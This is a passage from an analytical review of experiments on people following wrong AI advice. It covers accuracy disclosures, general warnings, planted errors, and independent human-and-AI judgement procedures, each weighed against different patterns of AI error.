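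In the first experiment, each of 175 students was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments tested 441 people online, some of whom read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table's last column covers samples that were equally close to the borderline but that the AI had labelled correctly.

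| Experiment and group | Followed the wrong labels | Made the same mistake after the AI was gone | Rejected right labels near the borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 1: Told nothing | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| 2: Warned | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 2: Not warned | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 3: Warned | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 3: Not warned | 35% | 24% | 3% |

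In the second experiment, people who read the warning rejected more of the wrong labels and no more of the right ones, which raises sensitivity (d′) from about 2.1 to 2.5. This is plausible because the task was easy. In the third experiment, people who had no AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, so anyone whom a warning persuaded to look properly could usually see the right answer. A warning can't help in this way when users can't judge the case for themselves.

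But in the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference to how often people followed wrong labels. Across the two online experiments combined, warned participants followed 24% of the wrong labels and unwarned participants followed 32%. The effect is probably real but small, and it may depend on details nobody has identified.

Vicente and Matute draw two further conclusions that their data support only weakly. They recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the groups who were told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ clearly from each other. They also conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people from the AI's bias after the AI was gone. They base this on the finding that only the unwarned group made clearly more mistakes than people who had never had the AI, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups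 could have been due to chance.

In the first experiment, the students who were told nothing followed more wrong labels than any other group, even though they estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. A warning that only tells people what they have already noticed may therefore add little.

Warnings have done no better with real chatbots. Chatbots provided by companies, hospitals and other organisations sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to such chatbots. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its diagnostic advice. In another,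 by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to be influenced by particular false claims.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured whether people became sceptical or checked anything. So when a warning fails, we usually can't tell whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the mistake. People may also have little reason to check an official source. In a case against Air Canada, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

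The review finds more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail, but its main evidence is the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. It reports that their descriptions improved how people checked errors in all three tasks, which overstates the results. None of the 18 studies compared riskier with safer kinds of question, so they cannot show whether people check more carefully where mistakes are more likely.

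### Practice with planted errors

An organisation can also insert deliberate mistakes into an advisor's output and then show users which ones they missed. This should help most when real mistakes are rare and people get little practice at finding them. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes close to testing this with a modern AI. Participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier code had performed, but no comparison group went without those results, so the improvement may have come from ordinary practice.

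Planted errors can also help an office estimate how often an advisor is wrong, because they show what share of mistakes the user catches. If a clerk finds mistakes in 5% of the advisor's own answers, never objects to a right one, and catches ten of 40 planted errors, then the clerk is catching about a quarter of the mistakes and the advisor is probably wrong about 20% of the time. Forty is a small sample, so the clerk's true catch rate could be from about 14% to 40%, which would put the advisor's error rate between about 12% and 35%. Even the low end of that range is more than twice the 5% that the clerk found.

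Planting mistakes works only if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, people will overestimate how watchful the clerk is and how reliable the advisor is. Someone also has to think of a mistake to plant it, so the method is likely to leave out mistakes that everyone in the office would make.

### Judging without seeing the advice

Another approach removes the need for people to judge the advice. In a procedure that Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the AI's answer.

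Berger and colleagues tested these rules on existing data. They combined the judgements people had made alone in the ten datasets with the AI's answers, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The combined answers were more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Where the AI had also explained its answers, the combined answers did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three.

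The procedure improved overall accuracy because the second person accepted more of the AI's answers, but it was worse at rejecting the wrong ones. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The procedure separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than ordinary advice did, with a d′ (a signal detection measure) of about 0.5 compared with 0.4. Accepting more answers helped overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice.

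Shared errors are the main limit. If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and everyone's mistakes are independent, the procedure's accuracy on two-choice questions is

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The others cover disagreements in which the second person sides with whichever is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is about 83%, better than either alone. But if both people make the same mistakes, the second person always repeats the first one's answer, and accuracy falls to 70%, which is worse than the AI alone.

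Mistakes that the first person shares with the AI are worse still, because the two agree and the second person never sees the case. In the ten datasets, this happened in about 10% of cases. A more expert second person can help only when the first person and the AI disagree. When the second person came from the most accurate third, even the least accurate first judges did 17 points better than with AI advice. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so an organisation has to weigh the gain in accuracy against that person's time.

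The procedure produces a record that could make people notice that an AI is unreliable, though the procedure alone does not. Suppose a user who is right 90% of the time answers two-choice questions separately from an AI, and their mistakes are independent. If the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the share of questions on which they disagree rises from 14% to 26%. An ideal observer who knew these rates could detect the change after about 60 questions, without learning any of the right answers. The user also never sees the AI's answers, so its bias can't shift the user's own standard the way an AI's bias did for the people judging dots and faces.

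### Which measure suits which error pattern

Researchers have mostly tested these measures with advisors that are wrong too often or fail on one kind of case, and seldom with advisors that have a constant bias or shared errors. In the table, "untested" means that no experiment seems to have covered that pair, and "not separated" means that the tests mixed several error patterns.

| Error pattern | Disclosing accuracy | Describing the failures | General warning | Planted errors | Independent judgements |
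|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent scattered errors | Less reliance on poor advisors | No pattern to describe | Not separated | Untested | Not separated |
| One error region | People followed less wrong advice | Clear gain in one of six regions | Helped in one of two experiments | Untested | Not separated |
| Constant bias | Untested | Tested only with a mine detector's false alarms | Untested | Untested | Untested |
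| Errors shared with the user | Agreement no longer misled people in one experiment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Cannot catch them when both agree |
| Rare errors, or a late decline | Untested | Untested | Telling people to be sceptical did not help during a decline | More hidden defects fixed, but no control group | Untested |
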